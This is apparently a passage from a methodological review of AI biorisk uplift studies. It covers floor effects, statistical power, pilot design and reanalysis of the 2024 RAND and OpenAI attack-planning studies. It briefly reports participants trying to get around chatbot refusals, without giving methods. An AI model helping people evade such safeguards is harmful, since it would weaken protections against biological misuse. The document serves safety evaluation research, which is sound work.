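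AI researchers have similarly argued about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly as they get larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how a pass mark can make steady improvement look like a jump, and advises researchers to use continuous scores where possible. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that the arithmetic of the GPT-3 models improved smoothly once nearly correct answers earned credit. The survey disputes their conclusion that the abilities therefore had not appeared suddenly. A nearly correct sum is evidence of progress but is still wrong, and the same applies to a nearly complete laboratory procedure.

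Partial credit also requires somebody to decide how much each step is worth. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026) warns that such scores are often arbitrary and that an effect can look substantial under one set and absent under another. Imagine a three-step task with these results:

| Furthest step reached | Internet-only group | AI-assisted group |
|---|---|---|
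| Step 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Step 2 | 20% | 45% |
| Step 3 (finished) | 20% | 15% |

If the steps earn 1, 2 and 3 points, the AI-assisted group leads by an average of 1.75 to 1.60. If finishing step 3 earns 6 points instead, the groups tie at 2.2, and if it earns 10, the AI-assisted group falls behind. Researchers who choose the point values after seeing the data can pick ones that give the result they want, so they should set the values in advance. They can also avoid points by reporting the share of each group that got at least as far as each step. Here, the AI-assisted group is 20 percentage points ahead at step 2 and 5 percentage points behind at step 3.

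Milestones are a simpler form of partial credit, but they help only if they are easier to reach than the final goal. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their milestones came fairly late in each task. On the virus-production task, 13.0% of the AI-assisted group reached the milestone, but about 18% met the final standard, judging by the reported figures. The researchers had lowered that standard before learning who was in which group. The milestone was therefore of little use for measuring progress among people who failed.

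Ordinal regression uses the order of the steps without assigning points to them. The usual version, the proportional-odds model, estimates a single odds ratio for AI's effect on reaching any given step. If the odds ratio is 2, AI doubles the odds of getting past the first step and doubles the odds of finishing. Because the model uses data from every step, it can detect a benefit even when almost nobody finishes. Hong and colleagues applied it to the Active Site trial and estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

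The drawback of a combined estimate is that it assumes AI helps equally at every step. In the made-up results above, the odds ratio is 2.25 for reaching step 2 but 0.71 for finishing. A single estimate would average these and could make it look as if AI helps people finish, even though fewer people finished with AI than without it. Researchers can guard against this by publishing the results for each step beside the combined estimate.

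### Estimating what lies below the floor

If a study has recorded many zeros, researchers can try to estimate the latent scores with a Tobit model, a regression designed for censored data. For a participant above the floor, the model uses the exact score. For a participant at the floor, it uses only the fact that the latent score was zero or lower, which has probability Φ(−μ/σ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the latent scores. Researchers find the values of μ and σ that best fit both kinds of observation, then compare the two groups' estimated latent means.

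Wang and Li report that Tobit models have consistently outperformed analyses that treat zeros as true scores. Ignoring a floor makes averages too high and variances too low, yet an earlier review they cite found that more than 57% of articles using t-tests ignored it. However, the standard Tobit model assumes that latent scores follow a normal distribution. *Clipped Matrix Completion* (2018) calls such assumptions strong and notes that they cause problems when researchers cannot safely make them. If 93% of a group scored zero, the estimate of the group's average would depend on the other 7% and on the assumed distribution of latent scores below the floor. Tobit models also don't help with pass-or-fail results, which have no spread of scores above the floor.

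When people give identical answers on a test, no later analysis can recover the differences between them. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) demonstrates this for a ceiling, and the same logic applies to a floor. In a simulated test, the proportion of perfect scores rose from 0.2% to 24.7% as the test-takers became more able. Among the top fifth, the rank correlation used to check how well the test separated people fell from about 0.55 to 0.28, and a scale designed with limits did no better than an ordinary one.

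Tobit models can help test whether a floor or ceiling explains a small effect. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on how AI-generated scenarios affect people's views of policy risks, found smaller effects on attitudes than on other outcomes. Many people might already have chosen the top of the scale, so the researchers reanalyzed the data with a Tobit model and found no evidence that a ceiling had suppressed the effects.

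A dispute in psychology, recounted in *Robustness of statistical methods* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019), resembles the argument over uplift studies. In 2008, Schnall reported that people who had seen words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. When a replication found no difference, Schnall argued that its participants had given ratings too close to the maximum for a difference to show. Other researchers tried a rank-based test, removed the extreme ratings and fitted a Tobit model, but still found no significant effect. In one simulation, the replication had 70% to 84% statistical power despite the ceiling. The ratings were high, but that alone did not show that they had hidden an effect.

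In Šimkovic and Träuble's simulations, bias and uncertainty generally grew as floor and ceiling effects became stronger, so standard tests need care near a limit. The bias also affected equivalence tests. In the censoring example, a true gain of 0.5 appears as 0.05. A researcher who had decided to ignore gains below 0.2 could then declare the groups equivalent because the floor had compressed the difference.

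A floor can also make AI falsely appear more useful to participants who try harder. Suppose researchers vary both pay and AI access, and higher pay moves participants from the bottom row of the censoring table to the top. The observed gain from AI rises from 0.05 to 0.45, although the true benefit is 0.5 in both rows. The researchers might conclude that effort increases the benefit of AI, when higher pay has only raised performance into the range the test can measure. To tell these explanations apart, they would need a scale on which poorly paid participants also score above zero.

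### Why early progress may not lead to success

Measuring early steps better can reduce floor effects but create another problem, because early steps may call for different skills from later ones. A chatbot can help a beginner decide where to start, while the last steps may depend on steady hands or on recognising that something has gone wrong. Completing some early steps also reflects activity more than competence. In the Active Site analysis, participants advanced a step on three of the tasks by requesting materials, even if they requested the wrong ones. On the DNA-assembly task, the AI-assisted group made its first requests sooner but requested the correct materials at a similar rate to the other group.

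AI can help many more people reach the final step of a task yet barely raise the share who complete it. Suppose AI doubles the share who reach the final step from 20% to 40%. If a tenth of those who reach it pass in each group, overall success rises from 2% to 4%. But the additional people who get there with AI's help may be less skilled than those who would have got there anyway. If only 1 in 50 of these additional people pass, overall success rises to just 2.4%.

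Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further within the study may be more likely to finish eventually. A longer study could check this by following participants until they succeed or give up. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* proposes the quicker approach of dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. In the first attempts of its three-day pilot, all four people who reached the third day passed it, but the six who had failed earlier did not attempt it. Giving those six a correctly prepared sample would have shown whether they could do the last part. However, because mistakes would no longer carry over from one stage to the next, success on separate segments would overstate how many people could complete the whole procedure alone.

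## Why small samples make the problem worse

The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference it is meant to detect. If low effort halves the difference between the groups and nothing else changes, the study needs four times as many people. But a floor also reduces the spread of scores, so it lowers statistical power only when it shrinks the difference proportionally more than the spread.

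### Comparing success rates

*Statistical primer*, a guide to power calculations, gives a standard formula for comparing two success rates. With 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, it becomes:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p₁ is the base rate, p₂ is the success rate with AI, and p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 is how many standard errors (the typical size of chance error) a difference must be from zero to count as significant. The 0.84 is the extra margin needed for 80% of studies to reach significance.

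Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%. The average rate is 0.3, so the first term is 1.96 × √0.42 = 1.27 and the second is 0.84 × √0.40 = 0.53. Squaring their sum, 1.80, and dividing by 0.2² gives 81 people per group. Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% requires about 430 per group. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* uses the same two rates for repeat surgery on broken ankles and gets 433.

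A low base rate does not always require a larger sample. If AI adds 15 percentage points whatever the base rate, a study needs fewer people to detect a rise from 5% to 20% than a rise from 40% to 55%. This is because the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), is only 0.0475 at a 5% success rate, compared with 0.24 at 40%.

| Assumed effect of AI | Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
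|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the success rate | 5% | 10% | 430 |
| Doubles the success rate | 20% | 40% | 80 |
| Adds 15 points | 5% | 20% | 75 |
| Adds 15 points | 40% | 55% | 170 |
| Triples the odds | 5% | 13.6% | 180 |
| Triples the odds | 40% | 66.7% | 55 |
| Triples the odds | 90% | 96.4% | 240 |

The low-effort objection depends on something like the first or third assumption, under which the gain in percentage points shrinks as the base rate falls. If AI instead adds a fixed number of points, a hard task with unmotivated participants is a fairly efficient test. Under the third assumption, a study in which nearly all participants succeed without AI needs even more people than one with a base rate of 5%.

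The required sample also depends on the smallest effect that matters. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they ask for 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, such as a fivefold gain. At a base rate of 5%, a trial with about 80 people per group has that power for a fivefold gain, but it would need about 720 per group to have the same power for a doubling.

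Researchers can recruit fewer participants if they use a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit from AI. This lowers the critical value from 1.96 to 1.645, so detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes 64 participants per group instead of 81.

### Comparing average scores

For scores on a scale, the sample size needed depends on the standardised effect *d*, which is the gain measured in standard deviations. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the formula n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*², or about 15.7/*d*², for each group. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes about 63 people per group.

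In the earlier censoring example, the standardised effect was 0.49 when 84% of the internet-only group scored above zero, so a study would need about 65 people per group. When only 7% scored above zero, the effect was 0.25, and a study would need about 250 people per group.

The required sample size increases roughly fourfold. With the same fall in raw gain but no change in the spread of scores, it would have increased about 64-fold. Even so, few laboratory trials could recruit four times as many participants.

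The figure of 250 is approximate because the formula works poorly when nearly all the scores are zero and a few are high. In this example, researchers would do better to ignore the size of the scores and compare the share of each group that scored above zero, 7% against 16%. This comparison needs about 185 people per group.

### What disengaged participants cost

When a share *s* of participants is idle, dilution multiplies the gain by 1 − *s*, so the required sample grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*)² if the spread of results stays the same. With 30% of participants idle, the study needs about twice as many participants (1/0.49).

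Medical researchers use the same rule for patients who do not follow their assigned treatment. Penn State's *Adjustment Factors for Sample Size Calculations* gives the example of a trial that needs 200 people per group. If 10% of the treated patients stop their treatment and 20% of the comparison group start one, the trial needs 409 per group. The equivalents in an uplift study are AI-assisted participants who never open the chatbot and internet-only participants who secretly use one. *Compliance in clinical trials* (1988) reports that, under certain assumptions, 30% non-compliance doubles the required sample size and 40% triples it.

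Idle participants increase the required sample size more than dropouts do. If 30% of people drop out and provide no result, Penn State's method is to divide the required sample size by 0.7, which raises 200 per group to 286. Organisers who plan for dropouts but not for idleness will therefore recruit too few people.

The doubling overestimates the sample needed for some pass-or-fail tasks. In the earlier dilution example, idle participants lowered the success rates from 20% and 40% to 14% and 28%. The full formula gives about 130 people per group for the lower rates, 1.6 times the original 81. The increase is less than double because the idle participants all fail, which reduces the variation in outcomes.

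The other two models of low effort have much larger consequences. When effort and AI were complements, low effort produced success rates of 10% without AI and 12% with it, and a study would need about 3,800 people per group to detect the difference. When they were substitutes, the rates were 10% and 35%, and 43 people per group would be enough. All the uplift studies with human participants listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* are too small for the first case, and no practical increase in recruitment would make them large enough.

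### When a few successes decide the result

Suppose a trial has 75 people in each group and AI doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%. On average, 3.75 people will succeed in the internet-only group and 7.5 in the AI-assisted group. These numbers typically vary by chance, the first by about 2 and the second by nearly 3, so in about 15% of such trials the AI-assisted group will have no more successes than the internet-only group.

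If 4 people succeed without AI, 13 must succeed with it for the difference to be statistically significant. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.037 for 13 successes and 0.061 for 12. One participant with a contaminated sample could therefore decide whether the trial reports uplift.

Medical researchers measure this sensitivity with a fragility index, the number of people whose outcomes would have to change for a significant result to stop being significant. The paper *The fragility index* reports a median of 2 across 123 trials of head and neck cancer treatments. In 58% of the trials, the index was no larger than the number of patients the researchers had lost track of. Uplift studies raise a similar worry, because organisers usually count people who quit as failures, and one or two of them might have succeeded if they had stayed.

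Very small studies can detect only very large effects. If each group has ten people and nobody succeeds without AI, at least five people in the AI group must succeed for the result to be statistically significant. In the Los Alamos pilot, three of the five internet-only participants succeeded within two attempts. Even if five out of five participants with AI had succeeded, the p-value would have been 0.44.

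A study can make up for a small number of people by collecting many results from each. Zhang and colleagues detected a rise in accuracy from about 5% to over 17% with 57 novices, although the two-proportion formula gives a required sample of about 105 people per group if each person gives one answer. Ten of the novices did the written tasks over two months, alternating between having AI and not having it, which allowed a comparison of each person's results with and without AI. Repeated answers from one person carry less information than the same number of answers from different people, and ten people are a narrow basis for conclusions about novices in general.

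*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* regards uplift studies as mainly descriptive and suggests choosing their size by a rule of thumb instead of by statistical power. Under this rule, the AI-assisted group should be about as large as the inverse of the probability that an attacker would stop using the AI after a failed attempt. If that probability is 5%, the group should have 20 people, which is also the average number of attempts that such an attacker would make if all of them failed. A group of 20 can reveal a good deal about how people use AI and where they get stuck, but it can provide only weak evidence that the risk is low, because the true success rate could be as high as 14% even if none of the 20 succeed.

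### Testing several outcomes

A study that tests many outcomes at the 5% level will probably find a significant difference in at least one by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five outcomes, each is tested at the 1% level, and 1.96 in the formula becomes 2.576. The sample needed to detect a rise from 20% to 40% then grows from 81 to about 121 per group. With only 81 per group, power falls from 80% to just under 60%.

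According to Penn State, researchers should correct for testing several main outcomes if they will announce an effect when any one of them is significant, but they don't need to if they require all of them to be significant. Hong and colleagues left their secondary outcomes uncorrected because each task tests a distinct laboratory skill. A critic of OpenAI's 2024 study complained that its correction was too strict.

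Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but makes real uplift easier to miss. In a safety study, missing real uplift is the more serious mistake, so the correction reverses the priorities that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Researchers can mostly avoid this trade-off by naming one main outcome in advance, provided that it is not one that almost everybody fails.

### Why significant results from weak studies exaggerate

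Low power also distorts positive results. In the example trial with 75 people per group, AI doubles the success rate, but 13 successes with AI and 4 without it would give a risk ratio of 3.25. A significant result will therefore usually overstate AI's effect considerably.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which statistically significant results overstate the true effect. The ratio is a harmless 1.12 at 80% power but becomes a problem below 50%. Below about 10%, a significant result also has a real chance of pointing in the wrong direction. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the ratio at about 2.9 when power is 13%.

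An exaggerated result can lead to a null result in a later study. Suppose a small pilot suggests that AI triples the success rate from 5% to 15%. Organisers who plan a trial around that result will recruit about 140 people per group. If AI only doubles the rate, to 10%, their trial has about 35% power and will probably not find a significant effect. Readers may then conclude that the first result was false or that participants in the second study did not try, even though the actual problem was that the organisers planned for too large an effect. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes the same sequence in drug trials.

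Statisticians disagree about whether researchers should calculate exaggeration ratios. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, argues that the ratios don't help researchers design studies or interpret results, and would rather teach the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that could be significant. Gelman replied that the calculations are useful wherever people select results for being significant. For uplift studies, the two approaches give much the same warning. The critical effect size is easier to explain, because if only gains of threefold or more can be significant in a trial, the trial will misreport a twofold gain.

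The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results, so it does not affect the average of all results if researchers publish everything. Researchers have published null results from several uplift studies, which limits the problem. The exaggeration returns when a company or a journalist cites only the studies with significant findings.

### Calculating power after a null result

After a null result, people often want to know whether the study had enough power. One way to answer is to assume that the true effect equals the observed effect and calculate the chance of detecting it. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that this "observed power" adds no information because the p-value determines it. In a one-sided test of the kind it analyses, a p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to 50% observed power, and a p-value of 0.20 to 21%. Every null result from such a test has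 observed power below 50%, so citing the low figure as proof that the study missed something only restates that the result was not significant.

A different calculation combines the base rate observed in the study with an effect that the researcher chooses independently of the study's results, such as a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues' figure of 36% power for the Active Site trial is an example. It depends on the internet-only group's success rate, the size of the groups and the chosen effect. The p-value does not determine it, because it would have been the same whether nobody or twelve people in the AI-assisted group had succeeded. The 36% is a rough figure, though, because the base rate comes from only five successes.

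Hoenig and Heisey also reject this second calculation as a way to interpret finished data. In their example, the estimated effect is 2 and the confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The interval includes 4, so the data do not reject an effect that large. But the study had 97% power to detect an effect of 4, so a reader who relied on power would wrongly conclude that the null result rules it out. In their view, the confidence interval already provides all the information that the power calculation is supposed to add.

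Gelman and Carlin also worry that researchers use power to excuse null results, but they defend calculating power after a study if the assumed effect comes from outside it. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) accepts that observed power cannot explain a single null result. It adds that researchers planning a study face the same uncertainty if they take their assumed effect from an earlier study. In one of its examples, the estimated power is 65%, but the data are compatible with any power from 6% to 99%.

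Hoenig and Heisey are right that a reader should look at the confidence interval before power. For the Active Site trial, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data do not exclude a doubling. Power at a stated effect is still useful for judging whether the design could have answered the question and for planning the next study. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for researchers to report what their uplift experiment did and did not have the power to show. Neither the interval nor power can show why the base rate was low, so neither can confirm that participants made too little effort.

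### What a pilot must estimate

Organisers need a base rate of success to choose a trial's sample size, but a small pilot gives an imprecise estimate. If 1 of 20 internet-only participants succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from about 1% to 24%. Detecting a doubling of the success rate would take about 60 people per group if the base rate were 24%, and about 2,300 if it were 1%.

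In *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, Teare, Dimairo and colleagues (2014) simulated pilots of different sizes and recommend 60 to 100 people in a single group to estimate a success rate. They tested true rates between 10% and 50%, and lower rates need larger samples for the same relative precision. If 5 of 100 people succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. Detecting a doubling of the success rate would take about 170 people per group if the true rate is at the top of that interval and about 1,000 if it is at the bottom.

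If a trial uses scores, its pilot must estimate how much they vary. Teare and colleagues recommend at least 70 people in total for this. In a review they cite, a quarter of the published trials would have needed five times as many participants if the planners had known the true variation. *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a reporting guideline for pilot trials, cites smaller figures, such as 15 per group for a medium effect and 25 for a small one. These groups are too small when most scores are at the floor. If 93% of internet-only participants score zero, a group of 25 will contain only about two people with other scores, and the estimate of variation will depend on them.

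The pilot should also measure how many people quit, how many stay but do nothing, and how often people who succeed at one task also succeed at another. Otherwise, the organisers cannot adjust for dilution or predict how many people will complete a whole sequence. The pay, time limits and scoring need to match the main trial, because a pilot with more motivated participants will overstate the base rate. Active Site planned its trial on an assumed base rate of 18.8%, almost three times the rate it observed. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots.

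Researchers should not base the assumed effect of AI on the pilot. Gelman and Carlin warn that estimates from small preliminary studies tend to be too large, especially when they look interesting enough to justify a bigger study. They are also wary of planning around the smallest effect that would matter, since the true effect may be smaller. That objection is weaker in safety research, where missing an effect too small to matter does little harm.

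Organisers can also treat the first participants in the main trial as an internal pilot and recruit more people if the success rate is too low. Teare and colleagues caution that this requires the main features of the design to stay fixed. Organisers who find that participants are not trying can recruit more people, but if they raise the pay partway through, they can no longer simply combine the early and later results.

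## The 2024 attack-planning studies by RAND and OpenAI

RAND and OpenAI each published an attack-planning study in January 2024, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Reviewers soon cited the two together, as in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which lists both as showing no significant uplift but warns that the samples were small. The studies tested models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They are still useful for checking the low-effort objection, because RAND published every team's score and OpenAI published how long its participants worked.

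### The RAND exercise

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest divided 45 researchers into 15 teams of three and asked each team to play a malicious group planning a biological attack. The main comparison used 12 teams, three for each of four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a chatbot labelled LLM A, and one had a different chatbot, LLM B. Only four teams therefore worked without AI. The study also included three extra teams, all with AI, to test how people with other backgrounds would do. Every team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours.

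Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, marked the plans from 1 to 9 for feasibility. Marks of 1 to 3 meant "untenable", 4 to 6 "problematic" and 7 to 9 "satisfactory". The experts marked the plans separately, discussed them at a two-day meeting and then submitted final marks. Each plan's overall viability score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational marks (the square root of their product), so a strong mark for one could not fully make up for a weak mark for the other.

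| Scenario | Internet only | LLM A and internet | LLM B and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight AI-assisted teams averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only average (p = 0.64). Teams with LLM A did slightly better than the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B did worse, but neither difference was significant. Using a simple average of the biological and operational marks instead of a geometric mean also puts the AI-assisted teams 0.22 points behind.

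### How hard the RAND teams worked

The exercise ran for seven weeks, but the 80 hours were a maximum and the participants had other work to do. All 45 were researchers, 27 at RAND and 18 at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm that helped to design and run the exercise. Mouton and colleagues list competing deadlines and commitments among the reasons the teams' approaches and results differed so much. This is good evidence that some participants could not give the exercise their full attention. However, it suggests that effort was uneven, which would favour one group over the other only by chance. Chance could matter a great deal because there were only four internet-only teams.

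The clearest sign of disengagement was that one internet-only team spent the first page of its plan for the fourth scenario disputing the scenario's premise. No other team did this, and the team scored 2.99, the lowest of the four internet-only teams. Disputing a premise doesn't necessarily show low effort, but if this team did try less hard than the others, its low score made AI look better. Without the fourth scenario, the internet-only average is 3.70 and the AI-assisted average is 3.14, so the AI-assisted teams trail by 0.57 points instead of 0.22.

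One of the extra teams, whose members were experienced chatbot users, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. RAND added this team after others had trouble getting useful answers from the models. Mouton and colleagues read the team's chat logs and talked to its members, then attributed its biological score mainly to diligent reading of published research. This supports the claim that effort raises scores, but not the claim that effort would have revealed a benefit from AI, because this team worked hard and hardly needed the model.

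Judging from the chat logs, the null result may also have an explanation unrelated to effort. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of its teams went back to ordinary web searches. LLM B refused less often, but it gave information in small pieces that the teams had to check, and one team thought it might have slowed them down. Another team said LLM B had given them the information they needed, but their plan was the worst of the 12. More determined participants might have gotten around some refusals, but the team of experienced chatbot users included people skilled at doing so, and this did not improve their plan.

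Role-play gave the participants a goal without an attacker's reasons for pursuing it. Some teams decided that the assigned objective was out of reach and settled for a lesser one. A committed attacker might have persisted, or might sensibly have settled too. In later work for *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, researchers gave participants a persona with a life history, motives and a path to radicalisation. A detailed persona may help participants think like an attacker, but it does not give them a reason to put in extra hours.

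Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more time, skill, resources or motivation might do better. As possible reasons for the null result, they list the participants' expertise, the limits of the study's design and the difficulty of the task, but not motivation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* raises another concern, that participants recruited from one organisation may help each other in ways that defeat the purpose of the study. If members of different RAND teams had done so, the gap between the groups could have narrowed even if everyone was working hard.

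### How close the plans came to the floor

The RAND plans were poor, but their scores did not cluster near the bottom of the scale. The internet-only scores ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, with a standard deviation of about 0.58, so their average was more than four standard deviations above the minimum of 1. The AI-assisted average was 2.3 standard deviations above the minimum, and the lowest score among the 12 main teams was 1.98. These figures are rough because there were so few teams, but with averages this far above the minimum, a floor at 1 would hide almost none of any benefit from AI assistance.

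None of RAND's 15 teams came near the score of 7 that a satisfactory plan required, and nine of the 12 main teams scored below 4. If RAND had recorded only whether each plan was satisfactory, every team would have failed, and this floor effect would have hidden any difference between the groups.

Low marks could still have concealed some progress, because an expert who finds a major flaw in a plan will give it a low mark even if the rest is much improved. Mouton and colleagues note that two plans can earn the same biological mark for very different reasons, and suggest dividing the criteria more finely. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, similarly recommends comparing why plans failed. Finer marking would help detect a benefit that AI had already provided, whether or not the participants were well motivated.

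### Team composition and noise

Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up mattered more than its access to AI. Their main evidence comes from the third scenario. Two extra teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots scored 2.12 and 1.25, while the experienced chatbot users scored 5.24. The teams that scored 1.25 and 5.24 both used LLM B, so AI access cannot explain the 4-point gap.

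This evidence is suggestive, but it rests on three teams that RAND chose for their backgrounds. The chatbot users also started and finished later than everyone else. Only four experts marked their plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' marks by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would put the plan at about 4.7, below the best of the main teams but still far above 1.25.

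If team composition has such large effects, it also makes any effect of AI harder to detect. A gifted planner can end up in an AI-assisted team by chance and raise that group's average more than the chatbot does. Mouton and colleagues want future studies to use more teams and match their skills more closely. These changes would help even if every participant had already worked as hard as possible.

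### What 12 teams could detect

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* compares RAND's 45 participants with OpenAI's 100, but each RAND team produced one plan, so RAND's main comparison used only 12 results, 4 from internet-only teams and 8 from AI-assisted teams. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI assistance that runs from a loss of about 1.25 points to a gain of about 0.80. The data are therefore evidence against a gain of a full point but are compatible with a smaller one. Adjusting for teams that made no real attempt would widen this range only modestly. If 30% of the teams had made no real attempt, a recorded gain of 0.80 would mean a gain of about 1.1 points for the rest.

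Mouton and colleagues estimate that their sample could detect a change of about 1.0 point, and that they would need ten times as many teams to detect a change of 0.22. Both estimates look optimistic. A difference of about 1.0 point is the smallest that would have been statistically significant, so if AI added that much, the study would have found a significant effect only about half the time. The study would have had 80% power only if the true gain were about 1.4 points or more. With ten times as many teams, RAND would have detected a true difference of 0.22 about one time in three, and it would have needed roughly 400 teams to detect it with 80% power.

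The small sample can therefore explain why RAND missed a small benefit, even if low effort played no part, but it is a less convincing explanation for missing a large one. If AI had truly added 0.2 points, the AI-assisted teams would still have finished at least 0.22 points behind about 20% of the time, compared with about 7% if it had added half a point.

The AI-assisted teams scored lower than the others, which is a further problem for the low-effort objection, because low effort can shrink a benefit but not turn it into a loss. A critic who blames low effort must therefore also attribute the lower scores to chance or argue that half-hearted use of a chatbot lowers scores. The second explanation is plausible, since Mouton and colleagues suggest that LLM B's teams may have accepted wrong information without checking it, but they lack the evidence to say whether this happened.

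### The OpenAI study

OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams. It recruited 50 experts with doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. In each cohort, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version with its safeguards.

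Each participant completed five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the marking rubrics. Its experts marked the answers without knowing who had used AI, giving each answer scores from 1 to 10 on three measures:

- Accuracy measured whether the answer included all the key steps.
- Completeness measured whether it included the practical details needed to carry them out.
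- Innovation measured whether it contained novel approaches.

GPT-4 was associated with accuracy gains of 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness gains of 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it ran.

### Time, pay and effort

Participants had five hours to complete the five tasks in live, proctored sessions. The median expert finished in 3.03 hours and the median student in 3.16, and only 2 of the 100 participants ran out of time. Each task took roughly 20 to 30 minutes, even though one required a complete method for producing a dangerous virus, including how to obtain the equipment and materials.

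Very few participants scored 9 or 10 on any task except the first, so most stopped with about two hours left and answers they could have improved. This does not prove that they were careless, since they may have thought their answers were complete. But it is the best evidence in either study that participants did less than a determined attacker would. Almost nobody reached the time limit, which also weakens the complaint that it held scores down.

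Walsh reports that OpenAI paid experts $100 an hour. An hourly rate does not reward better answers, and neither Walsh nor OpenAI mentions a bonus for them. If the pay covered only the time worked, an expert who left two hours early gave up about $200, which suggests that the expert either felt finished or badly wanted to leave. If the pay covered the whole session, experts could leave early without losing any money.

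It is unclear whether more work would have revealed more uplift. In the later study by Zhang and colleagues, extra time raised scores mainly for people who had AI, which would suggest that OpenAI's participants stopped too soon to get the full benefit. But participants in the later study used much stronger models, and GPT-4 might have provided all the useful help it could within half an hour.

Low effort could also have inflated OpenAI's results. OpenAI notes that people who search the internet sometimes leave out relevant details they find, even ones they consider important, whereas a language model produces long, detailed answers. Some of the gain in completeness may therefore reflect differences in how much participants wrote down of what they found. With a strong incentive to write full answers, the internet-only group might have closed part of that gap.

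AI-assisted participants could choose whether to use GPT-4. A small but notable share never used it, while others relied on it entirely. OpenAI acknowledges that participants who ignored the model would reduce any measured benefit, and adds that real attackers might also make the mistake of ignoring it.

Model refusals could explain the students' smaller gains without any difference in motivation. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations with GPT-4 included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts' conversations. OpenAI observed that students spent considerable time trying to get around the safeguards. Experts also asked more detailed questions. Because the experts had both more knowledge and a model that refused less often, nobody can tell how much each contributed to their larger gain.

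### Low scores and the marking rubric

A low accuracy score in OpenAI's study is poor evidence of low effort, because the rubric stopped giving credit in a category after a missed early step. Walsh points out that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right.

However, the accuracy scores were not all at the bottom of the scale. GPT-4 raised students to the level of experts who had only the internet on two of the five tasks, which could not have happened if nearly everyone had scored near the bottom. OpenAI also repeated its analysis with the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the scores and is less sensitive to their exact distribution, and got the same null result after correction.

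The floor effect appeared when OpenAI counted high scores instead of averaging all scores. A score of 10 meant completing a task successfully, but so few people scored 9 or 10 on the last four tasks that comparisons at those levels were uninformative. OpenAI therefore used 8 as its main threshold of concern. On the formulation task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that threshold, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Even if AI made no difference, chance would put at least four of the five experts who reached the threshold in the GPT-4 group about one time in six.

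Innovation scores were low in every group. OpenAI suggests that participants used well-known techniques because they knew these worked and didn't need new ones to complete the exercise. Unmotivated participants and sensible attackers would both choose familiar methods, so the low scores do little to distinguish low effort from good judgement. They also mean that the innovation measure had little chance of showing whether GPT-4 could help someone who needed a new approach.

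### The dispute over multiple testing

OpenAI compared five measures (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty) on five tasks in two cohorts, for a total of 50 comparisons. The Bonferroni correction for these comparisons lowered the p-value threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI says the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that outcome and made no correction.

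Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this footnote undermined the reassuring headline. He said the Bonferroni correction is for researchers who try many unrelated tests without a clear hypothesis and might find something by luck. He argued that OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that a language model makes people more accurate, and that the natural way to check it was a single test of total accuracy. Marcus concluded that OpenAI had underreported the risk, probably by accident.

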